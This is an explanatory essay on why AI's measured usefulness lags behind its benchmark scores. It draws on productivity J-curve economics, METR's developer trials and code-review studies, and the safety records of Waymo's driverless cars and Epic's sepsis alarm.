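Brynjolfsson and colleagues favour implementation lag, mainly because of what happened with computers. Computers did not reach their long-run share of business equipment, about 5%, until the late 1980s, so they had only just become common when Solow made his remark. Firms also had to redesign their work and train people, and when they installed large planning systems, they almost always spent several times more on this than on the hardware and software. In a study of firms' computer investments, the productivity benefits grew with time and peaked after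 about seven years.

They also show that productivity growth in one decade explains less than 1% of the variation in growth in the next. Slow growth now is therefore a poor reason to expect slow growth in the next decade, and no reason to expect an acceleration. In a technology's early years, productivity statistics can look the same whether or not it will eventually raise productivity.

### How a lag can cause mismeasurement

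*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) connects two of the four explanations. A machine that a firm builds for its own use can count as output. When staff instead spend the same hours inventing new procedures and training each other, the statistics usually include the hours but not the result.

A hypothetical firm uses the same labour and equipment, worth 100, every year and produces goods worth 100. It then adopts a new technology and devotes a tenth of its work to reorganising, so its output of goods falls to 90. The next year, the reorganisation is complete and output rises to 115. A statistician who sees only the goods and the usual inputs would conclude that productivity fell by 10% and then rose by 28%.

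But during the reorganisation, the firm produced goods worth 90 and new procedures that cost 10 to create. If the procedures were worth their cost, total output was still 100 and productivity did not fall. Afterwards, the procedures are an input that the statistician doesn't see. If they last five years and the firm needs a 10% return on them, using them costs about 3 a year (2 for wear and 1 for the return). The firm then produces 115 from inputs worth 103, so its productivity is about 112 on the original scale.

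| Year | Goods produced | Uncounted reorganisation | Measured productivity | True productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| During | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| After | 115 | 0 | 115 | 112 |

Measured productivity is first too low and then too high. It dips before it climbs, which gives the J-curve its name.

In this model, the lag causes the mismeasurement. If the firm could reorganise instantly and for free, there would be no investment for the statistician to overlook. If reorganising took half as much work, measured productivity would fall by only 5. Counting the new procedures as an investment could also remove the error, but the firm would still have to spend the year reorganising.

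For computers, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that counting the hidden investments would make productivity 15.9% higher than the official figure at the end of 2017. Their correction is still upward after decades of computer use because real firms have kept investing, whereas the invented firm reorganised only once and its correction ended up downward. They explain in an earlier paper that measured productivity growth is too low when the hidden investments accumulate faster than output grows, and too high when they accumulate more slowly.

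Any such correction depends on what the hidden investments are worth. If the invented firm's new procedures were useless, its true productivity during the reorganisation was 90, and the statistician was right. Economists sometimes use share prices to estimate the value of hidden investments. In one study that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, each dollar of computer capital was associated with about $10 of stock-market value, which the researchers took as evidence of large hidden assets. If investors expect too much of a technology, this method may count assets that do not exist.

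The J-curve involves an error in measuring economic output, which is only partly parallel to an error in an AI benchmark. Counting a firm's new procedures would correct the economic figures, but it wouldn't show whether a benchmark is accurate.

### Objections to the comparison with AI

AI needs less physical rebuilding than electricity did, since an office can start using a new model over the internet. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also point out that once one machine has learned a skill, others can copy it almost immediately, which was never true of motors. Online shopping took from 1999 to 2017 to grow from 0.2% to nearly 10% of American retail sales, partly because it needed a new distribution network. But computers didn't need new factory buildings either, and most of the cost of large business systems still came from redesigning work and training people. AI may well spread faster than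 electricity did, but it may still need the same costly redesign and training.

Unlike an electric motor, AI may also help with its own integration. A coding agent can write software that connects it to a firm's records, and a chatbot can draft new procedures. It's unclear how much time this saves, since managers still have to decide who should do what. If it saves a lot, better models will both do better work and shorten the lag, and unreliable models will prolong it. Reliability and lag would then be even harder to separate than they were with electricity.

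A third problem is that people choose electricity and computers as examples because those technologies succeeded. A fair comparison would include technologies that disappointed, such as supersonic passenger jets, which looked promising but which airlines no longer fly. We don't yet know which group a particular use of AI belongs to. Even successful technologies need not take the same time to produce gains. David (1989), in *Computer And Dynamo*, a longer version of the 1990 paper, stresses that such transitions depend on particular circumstances and earlier choices, so the forty years that electricity took don't predict how long AI will take.

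### Evidence of a J-curve from AI in factories

In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for a J-curve in individual factories and firms, using Census Bureau surveys for 2017 and 2021. The AI did tasks such as inspecting products, predicting when equipment would need maintenance and forecasting sales. The surveys predate ChatGPT, so they provide little evidence about language models. Adoption was still low. In *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that 22.8% of about 28,500 plants reported any use of AI as of 2021. Plants were more likely to use it if they already had cloud computing and predictive software, which fits the idea that AI depends on earlier investments.

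The first half of the J, the initial fall in productivity, appears in the data. After allowing for other differences between plants, the researchers found that a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with 1.33% lower productivity. A second method, meant to isolate the effect of AI, implies a loss of about 44%. That figure applies only to plants whose adoption depended on having enough AI expertise, and the researchers don't consider it representative of digitally advanced businesses. Both estimates are negative, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

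McElheran and colleagues attribute the losses to costly adjustment and "not just mismeasurement". Plants that used AI had more half-finished goods waiting in production, bought more robots and cut jobs. At older plants, about half of the productivity loss was linked to dropping management practices that had worked well. These losses are partly real, whereas the invented firm's lost output was all hidden investment. If only 6 of the 10 units that firm gave up had gone into useful new procedures and the other 4 had been lost to disruption, its true productivity during the reorganisation would have been 96.

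Some of these adjustment costs could also come from unreliable AI. McElheran and colleagues suggest that a manufacturer unsure whether its AI will work might run a second production line as a backup. This expense would look like a reorganisation cost, but a more reliable system would make the backup unnecessary.

There is also evidence for the later rise in the J-curve. Among younger plants, the same increase in AI use was associated with about 2% higher growth in output per worker from 2017 to 2021. Among firms of all ages, greater AI use was associated with 0.8% growth in employment, while employment in manufacturing as a whole fell by 1.5%. Younger firms also had smaller early losses. This resembles electrification, when owners of old but usable factories had less reason to rebuild. However, younger firms may also have chosen easier uses for AI.

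The Census Bureau published an earlier version of the paper as *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025). That version's abstract claimed "causal evidence" of a J-curve, but the abstract of the December draft does not use that phrase. Other studies disagree about AI's short-term effect on productivity, perhaps partly because some cover larger, better-prepared firms.

The researchers also don't know what year each plant adopted AI, and their performance data end in 2022, so they can't say when the losses typically turn into gains. An early loss alone wouldn't show whether a plant is reorganising in a way that will later bring gains or using an AI system that doesn't work. The later growth is better evidence of gains, but it comes only from businesses that survived, so the average may leave out some where AI never helped.

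## Trials of AI tools with experienced programmers

The businesses in those surveys chose whether to use AI, so the adopters may have differed from the rest in ways the researchers couldn't see. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning AI use at random. METR ran one with experienced programmers in early 2025 and found that they took longer when they could use AI. The result became well known, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel later raised it in an interview with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

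*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 16 developers who work on open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When they could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

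The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. Before starting, they had forecast that it would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% time saving, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 2% to 39% for the slowdown. The true effect could have been small or large, but a 20% reduction in time doesn't fit the data. The 19% estimate of the slowdown includes a correction, because the tasks on which AI was allowed happened to be slightly harder. Comparing the average times without this correction gives a slowdown of 34%.

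### What random assignment can and can't do

Random assignment determined which tasks allowed AI, so the developers couldn't reserve AI for the tasks it suited best. They also had to list their tasks before the assignment. Otherwise, a developer with AI might have split one job into several small ones and appeared more productive.

Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) report trials with a different design, in which three companies gave a random subset of their developers access to an AI tool that suggests code. Across 4,867 developers, using the tool raised the number of completed tasks by 26%, with a standard error of 10 percentage points. Developers with access could still choose whether to use the tool, and less experienced developers adopted it more and gained more from it. METR's developers were all very experienced, which may be one reason for the different result.

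METR's developers could also choose to work by hand when AI was allowed, and they did so on 16% of such tasks in the screen recordings that METR labelled. This makes the slowdown puzzling, because someone who can always decline AI shouldn't lose time by having the option. Becker and colleagues suggest the developers overestimated AI and so used it even when it didn't help. After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor. One said working with AI felt like less effort, a benefit that completion times don't measure.

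The trial largely controlled whether developers used AI, so slow adoption can't explain the result. But it measured AI's usefulness only for people with these skills, using these tools on these projects. The developers knew their code so well that AI had little to add, and it seemed to slow them more on the kinds of task they knew best. The projects also had unwritten rules. One developer explained that a certain line of code had to stay so the program would still work with older data, but the model didn't have that information. Adopters could write such rules down, and the same model might then save time. Becker and colleagues say AI may also speed up work on new projects or unfamiliar code.

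### Weak tools or unpractised users

METR (2026) notes that the best models of early 2025 could solve 40 to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test built from 500 real issues in open-source projects. One reading of the trial is that such scores overstated how much the models could help. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and all reported having to modify its code. When they could use AI, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output.

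The other reading is that the developers hadn't learned to use the tools or, as in Gans's model, didn't know where AI fails. They did have some idea of where it would help, since AI didn't slow them down on tasks where they forecast savings of at least a third. They seem to have ranked their tasks fairly well by how much AI would help, while expecting too much from it on nearly all of them.

Fifteen of the 16 developers had used chatbots or similar tools before, but only seven had used Cursor. AI slowed those seven about as much as the others, though they should have done better if inexperience with Cursor caused the slowdown. Leaving out up to the first eight tasks each developer did with AI didn't change the result much either. Developers also didn't clearly improve over their first 50 hours with Cursor.

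For developers with more than 50 hours of Cursor use, AI appeared to cut task time by about 25%, but this estimate came from a single developer. After publication, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. AI had slowed this developer down. With both developers included, the estimated saving falls from 25% to roughly zero.

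This is decent evidence that the slowdown didn't come from a lack of basic skills that people can learn in a few days. It tells us very little about the effect of months of practice. The developers also chose how much to practise, and someone who spends 100 hours with a tool may do work that suits it. Becker and colleagues add that heavy users may become slower without AI, which would make AI appear to speed them up. To measure the effect of practice, researchers would have to assign practice at random too, for example by giving half of a group three months with the tool before testing everyone.

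Even a clear learning effect wouldn't put all the responsibility on the users. A tool that saves time only after 100 hours of practice is less useful than one that saves time on the first day, and its developer could improve it by making it easier to learn.

### Developers who won't work without AI

METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues explained in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they didn't trust its results. The table compares the two trials. A negative number means AI saved time.

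| | 2025 trial | Follow-up, returning developers | Follow-up, new developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
| Change in time when AI is allowed | +19% | −18% | −4% |
| Confidence interval | +2% to +39% | −38% to +9% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the follow-up's intervals include zero. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls the data very weak evidence of the size of the increase. The main problem was that more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably led more developers to refuse.

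In METR's surveys, 30 to 50% of the developers who did take part said they hadn't submitted some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without. Another never finished any of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Some developers also ran AI agents on one task while working on another, so they found it hard to say how long each task took.

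Random assignment can't correct for developers withholding tasks they don't want to do by hand, because it applies only to the tasks they submit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour by hand. AI cuts four of them to 20 minutes and makes no difference to the other six, so its true effect is to save 160 of 600 minutes, or 27%. If she withholds two of the four, a trial would on average find a saving of 80 out of 480 minutes, or 17%. A better model then cuts the four tasks to five minutes each, which raises the true saving to 37%. If she is now unwilling to do any of the four by hand and withholds them all, the trial would find no saving.

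In this example, AI becomes more useful, so adoption rises, which makes AI look less useful. A forecaster who trusted the trial would conclude that the benchmark scores had overstated the new model's ability.

We don't know how large this distortion was in METR's data. Developers who refuse to work without AI expect a large benefit from it, but METR's earlier participants also expected one while AI was slowing them down. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, starts from an overall time saving of about 6%. Adjusting for selection among both tasks and developers raises this to about 20%, under assumptions that deliberately favor large savings.

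The change among returning developers, from a slowdown to a probable speedup, also has several possible explanations. Between the two trials, the models improved and the developers gained months of practice with them. The developers who returned may also have differed from those who didn't. The trials weren't designed to separate these effects.

METR is considering several new designs. It could run shorter experiments with better pay, so that fewer people refuse to take part. It could require each participant to use AI for all their tasks or for none, which would make it harder for participants to hold back particular tasks but would probably deter even more people from joining. Or it could give everyone the same fixed tasks, though these might be less like their real work.

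Surveys are easier to run, but people's estimates of their own gains can be badly wrong, as the 2025 trial showed. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. This is partly because people use AI for tasks that weren't worth doing before, such as building an interactive dashboard their project hardly needs. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group.

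### Code that passes the tests but isn't good enough to use

To understand the slowdown, METR also tested how AI performed without human help. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two of the trial's projects and passed the original developers' automated tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its attempts and judged that none was ready to use. Four of the 15 had passed the developers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation.

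The staff estimated that fixing these four would take 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time the original developers had needed for a task. The staff could compare the AI's code with the finished human version, so someone without that version might need longer.

In a larger study, METR recruited open-source maintainers, who review proposed code changes, called pull requests, and decide which ones to merge into a project. METR showed four maintainers 296 pull requests written by five AI models for 95 of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written the code.

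The maintainers also reviewed 47 human pull requests that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore counts 68% as a score of 100%, so a model whose code the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. On this scale, the models' scores from maintainers were on average 24 points below their scores from the automated tests. The maintainers would not have merged about half of the AI code that passed the tests. Without the adjustment for human code, the average difference between the two scores is 35 points.

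Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that tests taken from a pull request may check for one particular solution and fail others that work. METR checked 27 problems for this and found it in only one, so leniency was the larger error in its sample.

If we take a score of 60% to mean that 60% of a model's code is ready to merge, the quality problems that the tests miss count as measurement error. As with the bar exam, the tests may be accurate about what they cover and still leave out much of the job. But METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of better work, since they had only one attempt, while human developers usually get comments and revise their code. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems.

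A firm could supply such instructions, use software to correct the formatting, or have a second agent check the documentation, so some of the shortfall in quality may be due to slow adoption. Other failures would be harder to fix. Maintainers rejected some code because it didn't solve the problem or broke something else, and a person may have to notice such a fault before anyone can correct it.

AI companies can also supply the missing code quality by improving their models. METR found that the improvement from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet was mostly in code quality. A firm that wrote better instructions for the older model might have got some of the same benefit, so we can't tell from a rejection alone whether the model or the firm is to blame.

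A follow-up study could give the agents the maintainers' comments, let them revise, and time all the human work. Adopters could get the missing quality with little effort if five minutes of comments made most of the code acceptable, but the automated score would still overstate the time saved if that took 26 minutes of expert work. METR proposes a comparison of this kind, measuring how long AI agents and people take to produce a finished change.

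### Programmers' output in 2026

The models in METR's 2025 trial are long out of date, and the largest recent studies use records of ordinary work instead of trials. Those studies' results differ, partly because they measure different things. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) reviewed research on AI coding assistants and found 187 different measures of productivity or related outcomes. A study typically uses five of them.

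Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft, their employer, after it introduced Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. They used colleagues who never adopted either tool to estimate how many pull requests early adopters would have merged without the tools. Early adopters merged 24% more than this estimate (interval 14.5% to 33.7%), and the gain didn't clearly fade over four months. The engineers already had other AI tools, so 24% is the gain from adding coding agents, and the gain over having no AI could be larger.

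Merged code has already passed review, which avoids the main problem with automated tests. But engineers can increase the number of merges by making smaller changes, and they chose for themselves whether to adopt the tools. Murphy-Hill and colleagues checked for differences between the groups by repeating the analysis as if the tools had arrived in October 2025, and found no effect at that date. This check would miss anything else that changed for adopters in January. Microsoft also owns GitHub and sells AI tools.

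The study suggests that some slow adoption has little to do with reliability. Engineers' odds of trying Copilot CLI were more than three times as high when over a quarter of the colleagues who shared their manager's manager already used it as when none did. If engineers were copying each other, some of those who hadn't tried it might have found it just as useful, which would be the simplest form of diffusion lag. But engineers who work near each other may also have similar tasks, and the tool may suit some tasks better than others.

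*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared 718 firms that adopted AI at different times, with data up to March 2026. After firms adopted coding agents, their engineers wrote 30% more lines of code and 23% more pull requests, but the number of tasks and projects they completed didn't rise significantly. The estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. These figures average over everyone at a firm, including engineers who didn't use the agents, so a 23% rise could mean that half of the engineers produced 46% more and the rest didn't change.

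*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found a similar pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Autocomplete increased commits, which are saved changes to code, by 40%. The cumulative increase was 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous agents. The increases were much smaller closer to the finished product. According to Quartz (2026), interactive agents led to 741% more lines of code, 65% more code submitted for review and 20% more releases. App stores gained a moderate number of new apps, but total app use didn't rise.

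Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the human steps in making software. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, meaning neither replaces the other well. In a standard economic formula with this elasticity and equal weights, output is (½a⁻³ + ½h⁻³)^(−1/3), where a is AI's contribution and h is human effort, both starting at 1. If human effort stays the same, doubling AI's contribution raises output by 21%, and no increase, however large, can raise it by more than 26%.

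Chen and Stratton identify code review as one of these human bottlenecks. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of the code needed revision.

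## Driverless cars and a hospital alarm: reliability learned from use

Nobody can review a driverless car's decisions before the car acts on them, the way a reviewer can check code before anyone uses it. The car therefore has to be reliable from its first day without a driver, but its developer can't find out exactly how reliable it is without putting it on the road. Developers overcame this problem gradually, over about two decades. Hospitals, by contrast, adopted an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and learned only later that it missed most cases.

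### From test drives to paid rides

Google started its self-driving car project in 2009. By 2015, the fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode, according to *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND. Trained operators almost always sat behind the wheel, ready to take over. The cars had 11 crashes, none fatal.

The project later became Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, and began a limited service in Austin in 2024, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body.

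Waymo (2023) announced in February of that year that its cars had driven their first million miles with nobody at the wheel. Weekly rides grew from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. They had passed 400,000 by February 2026, and the service covered 15 American cities by October, according to *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). Waymo's safety data show a total of 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. The cars drove about 50 million of those miles in the last three months, or about a million every two days.

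### How use improves reliability

As driverless technology improves, developers can test their cars in more realistic conditions and collect better data, which they use to improve the technology further. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compare this loop with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. The process took a few hours for AlphaZero but over two decades for cars, because each round of driving could be only somewhat larger than the last without putting too many people at risk.

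The size of each round matters because many hazards are rare. Suppose a car misjudges a kind of roadworks that it meets once every 10 million miles. Google's test fleet would have had an 88% chance of never meeting it in 1.3 million miles. At its mid-2026 pace, Waymo would meet it about five times every three months. Its engineers could then recreate it in simulation and test every new version of the software on it.

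The loop is harder to see in Waymo's crash rates. The company reported 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same areas after 170 million, 220 million and 271 million miles. For serious injuries, the figure improved from 92% to 95%, but the latest one is based on only about three crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, finds clearer progress in California's official data, which count any contact, however minor. Collisions fell from about 10 per million miles in the second quarter of 2026 to 6.0 in the third. The cars needed help from remote staff just as often, about 4.9 times per thousand miles. So the main benefit of experience may be that Waymo has kept roughly the same safety record while expanding into new places.

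When use improves reliability, it's easy to mistake cause for effect. Suppose two companies have identical driverless cars, but one has a permit for 1,000 and the other for ten. Five years later, the first company has safer cars and more passengers. Someone comparing the two might conclude that passengers chose the first company because its cars were safer, when in fact its cars became safer because the larger permit allowed more use.

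This also makes it hard to decide when to allow the cars on public roads. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) points out that imperfect cars might become safe sooner if people used them, and so save more lives overall. But a crash by a car released too early could cause a backlash that stopped the industry. Waiting for proof of safety would avoid that risk but take an extremely long time.

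### Why test drives can't prove that a car is safe enough

Kalra and Paddock asked how many miles driverless cars would have to drive without killing anyone to show they were at least as safe as human drivers. In 2013, American traffic crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. If a car has a probability F of a fatal failure in any one mile, its chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ, or about e^(−Fn) when F is tiny.

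To be 95% confident, we need a distance over which cars with the human death rate would have only a 5% chance of causing no deaths. Setting e^(−Fn) to 0.05 gives n = −ln(0.05)/F. Since −ln(0.05) is about 3.0 and F is 0.0000000109, n is about 275 million miles. Over that distance, cars with the human death rate would cause about three deaths on average.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour covers 21.9 million miles a year. The table applies the same formula to injuries and crashes, using the human rates in the RAND report.

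| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without one | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | About 2 months |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | About 4 weeks |

Driving 275 million miles is enough only if nobody dies. After one death, the cars would need a total of about 435 million miles to reach the same confidence. Even cars half as deadly as human drivers would probably fail the original test, because they would have a 78% chance of at least one death in 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the death rate to within 20% requires observing 96 deaths. That would take 8.8 billion miles if the cars are as deadly as human drivers, and more if they are safer. Waymo would need more than 40 years to drive 8.8 billion miles at its mid-2026 pace.

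Some kinds of reliability therefore can't be measured before large-scale use. Google's 1.3 million test miles gave almost no evidence about deaths, because average human drivers would have had a 98.6% chance of killing nobody over the same distance. After years of public service, Waymo has now driven nearly 275 million miles, but it acknowledges that this is still too few to test its record on deaths separately.

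Developers can use other evidence before launch. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and substituted its software for the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. Like other benchmarks, this one is limited by its choice of cases. They all come from human mistakes, so the test could miss mistakes that only a machine would make.

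### How safe Waymo's cars have turned out to be

Waymo's figures come from the company, but independent evidence is mostly consistent with them. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the study behind the IIHS announcement, compared driverless-vehicle crash reports from 2021 to 2024 with police records of human crashes. Companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, while human drivers don't report about half of all crashes, so the comparison included only the 22% of driverless-vehicle crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police.

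On this basis, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles, and 81% fewer injury crashes, which is very close to Waymo's own figure of 82%. The advantage ranged from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco, except in Austin, where Waymo had 4% more crashes but had driven relatively little.

Like the AI in Gans's model, the cars are better at some things than others. In Waymo's data, they had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes, which can include other drivers hitting the back of a Waymo.

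The comparison favors the cars in two ways. The human drivers include drunk and tired people, so sober, attentive drivers would be a tougher standard. Waymos also often travel with nobody on board who could get hurt. In California, they drove nearly half their miles without a rider in the third quarter of 2026. The second problem is probably minor, because crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle were also 82% rarer, and airbags inflate whether or not the Waymo has a passenger.

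### An alarm that relied on what doctors already knew

Epic, which makes record-keeping software for hospitals, developed a tool that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the risk is high. It seemed accurate in internal tests, and hospitals adopted it before outside researchers had tested it. An outside evaluation in 2021 showed that it did far worse in practice. Narayanan and Kapoor report that it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts.

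One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis. So in tests on past records, the tool could do well partly by detecting that a doctor had recognised the disease. An alarm would be most useful before a doctor recognises it, when the tool doesn't have this clue.

Suppose that 100 patients develop sepsis and doctors recognise 60 of them without help. The tool flags those 60 because of their antibiotics, along with 10 of the other 40. A test on the records would show that it caught 70% of cases. But doctors would learn of only 10 cases from its alerts, and it would miss 75% of the patients who needed it.

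False alerts are hard to avoid when a disease is uncommon. If 5% of patients have sepsis and the tool flags a third of those patients and 15% of everyone else, about nine in ten alerts are false. Doctors may then start to ignore all the alerts, including the correct ones.

The sepsis tool is a clear case of measurement error, and fast adoption made its effects worse. If hospitals had waited for an outside test, they would have avoided most of the false alerts. Wide use didn't automatically improve the tool either, because a developer can learn from the alarm's mistakes only if someone records the false alerts and the patients it missed.

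### Believed and true reliability

People decide whether to use a system based on how reliable they think it is, and they may overestimate or underestimate its reliability. In the invented firm from earlier, the AI's test score was 0.9. Employees used the AI for 30% of their tasks at a reliability of 0.6 and would have used it for 80% at 0.9. That example assumed they knew the AI's true reliability, but in the table below they may be wrong about it.

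| Believed reliability | True reliability | Tasks given to AI | Value | Gap from the promised 0.9 | Tasks that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 30% | 0.18 | 0.72 | 12% |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 30% | 0.27 | 0.63 | 3% |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 80% | 0.48 | 0.42 | 32% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 80% | 0.72 | 0.18 | 8% |

In the second row, the test score is accurate and the whole gap comes from low use. A better model wouldn't help until the employees noticed the improvement. In the third row, employees trust the AI too much, and the usefulness gap is smaller than it would be if they knew how reliable it was. But nearly a third of all the firm's tasks go wrong. The gap counts only successes, so a forecaster who tracked only the gap could mistake the employees' overconfidence for progress.

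Hospitals that trusted Epic's internal tests fit the third row. Driverless cars may fit the second, though the evidence is thinner. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state road-safety officials, complains that people have expected driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. But someone can know that the cars crash less often and still want a higher standard for machines. That person's refusal to ride would come from their values, and better data wouldn't change it.

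Mistaken beliefs can make the two explanations easier to separate for a while, because an improvement in a model doesn't change how much people use it until they notice the improvement.

### What corrects a mistaken belief

California has required companies that test driverless cars to report crashes since 2014, and the federal government introduced a similar rule in 2021. Neither rule makes it easy to compare the cars with human drivers, because companies must report crashes but not miles driven. Only Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage. Of the 159 crashes that IIHS judged serious enough for a police report, 70 involved other companies' vehicles, and nobody outside those companies can tell whether that number is high for the distance they drove.

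Outside checks also take time. The IIHS study came out in July 2026 but covered crashes only up to 2024, when Waymo had driven less than a fifth of its current mileage. IIHS president David Harkey said the reporting system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring" of a large expansion.

Visible failures change people's minds faster, but they can mislead. Enrico (2026) reports in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, although the rate per mile fell and most of the crashes were minor. A resident who followed the news would have heard about more crashes while the cars were getting safer. Some failures do reveal defects, and CBT News mentions several recent Waymo recalls.

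The sepsis tool's most serious failures were the patients it missed. Doctors noticed false alerts because the alerts interrupted them, but a missed patient produced no alert, so somebody had to compare the alerts with later diagnoses to find the error.

Liability gives insurers a reason to measure reliability carefully, because they pay for the damage. In research by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers over 25 million miles. But liability can also lead people to hide failures. Many human drivers don't report crashes, to avoid higher premiums, and a hospital that fears lawsuits might have a similar reason not to publish what its alarm missed.

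A rule requiring companies to report miles driven as well as crashes would probably help most. It could raise trust in a safe car or lower trust in a dangerous one, while news about individual crashes can usually only lower trust.

### Whether office work is different

Driverless cars and hospital alarms are specialised systems whose mistakes can kill people. Mistakes in office work usually do less harm and are easier to learn from, so these two cases may not help much in explaining the usefulness gap there.

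The RAND formula supports this objection. To be 95% confident that its AI fails on fewer than 5% of tasks of one kind, an office needs to see only 59 successes in a row. For fewer than 1%, it needs 299. In the earlier example of a 60-minute task, skipping the check saved more time than checking only if the AI's reliability was above about 0.987. About 230 successes in a row would show that, and a team with 20 such tasks a day could reach that number in under three weeks. Checking all 230 at 15 minutes each would take about 58 hours, a modest complementary investment compared with years of test drives.

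The team would need much longer to check for rare but serious mistakes, such as sending one client's confidential files to another. To show that this happens less than once in 100,000 tasks, it would need about 300,000 tasks without an incident, or about 60 years of work. Firms could reach that number sooner by pooling their results. But the Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that this learning may have to happen separately in each organisation, because much of what organisations know is unwritten and many don't want to share sensitive data.

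The count also assumes that the system stays the same. Waymo combines crashes from all versions of its software because it would have too few miles to judge each version separately. An office that gets a new model every few months likewise uses each one too little to judge how often it makes rare mistakes.

Feedback can also be slower in offices than on the road. People notice a car crash immediately, but a wrong figure in a report can go unnoticed for months, and people have less reason to look for mistakes that seem minor. In this respect, office work is more like the hospital alarm than the car. A firm that wants to know how reliable its AI is would have to look for mistakes deliberately, for example by having someone redo a random sample of the work without seeing the AI's answer.

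## AI as Normal Technology: an account that uses both explanations

Driverless cars and the sepsis alarm are examples in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They expect AI to matter as much as electricity or the internet did, but think its economic effects will take decades. They base this forecast on both misleading tests and slow adoption by organisations, so it depends on how the two explanations interact.

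### Four stages from a new method to its effects

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption follows, then diffusion, which may require new kinds of firms, customs or laws. AI's benefits and harms come mainly from its use, so a laboratory breakthrough changes little by itself.

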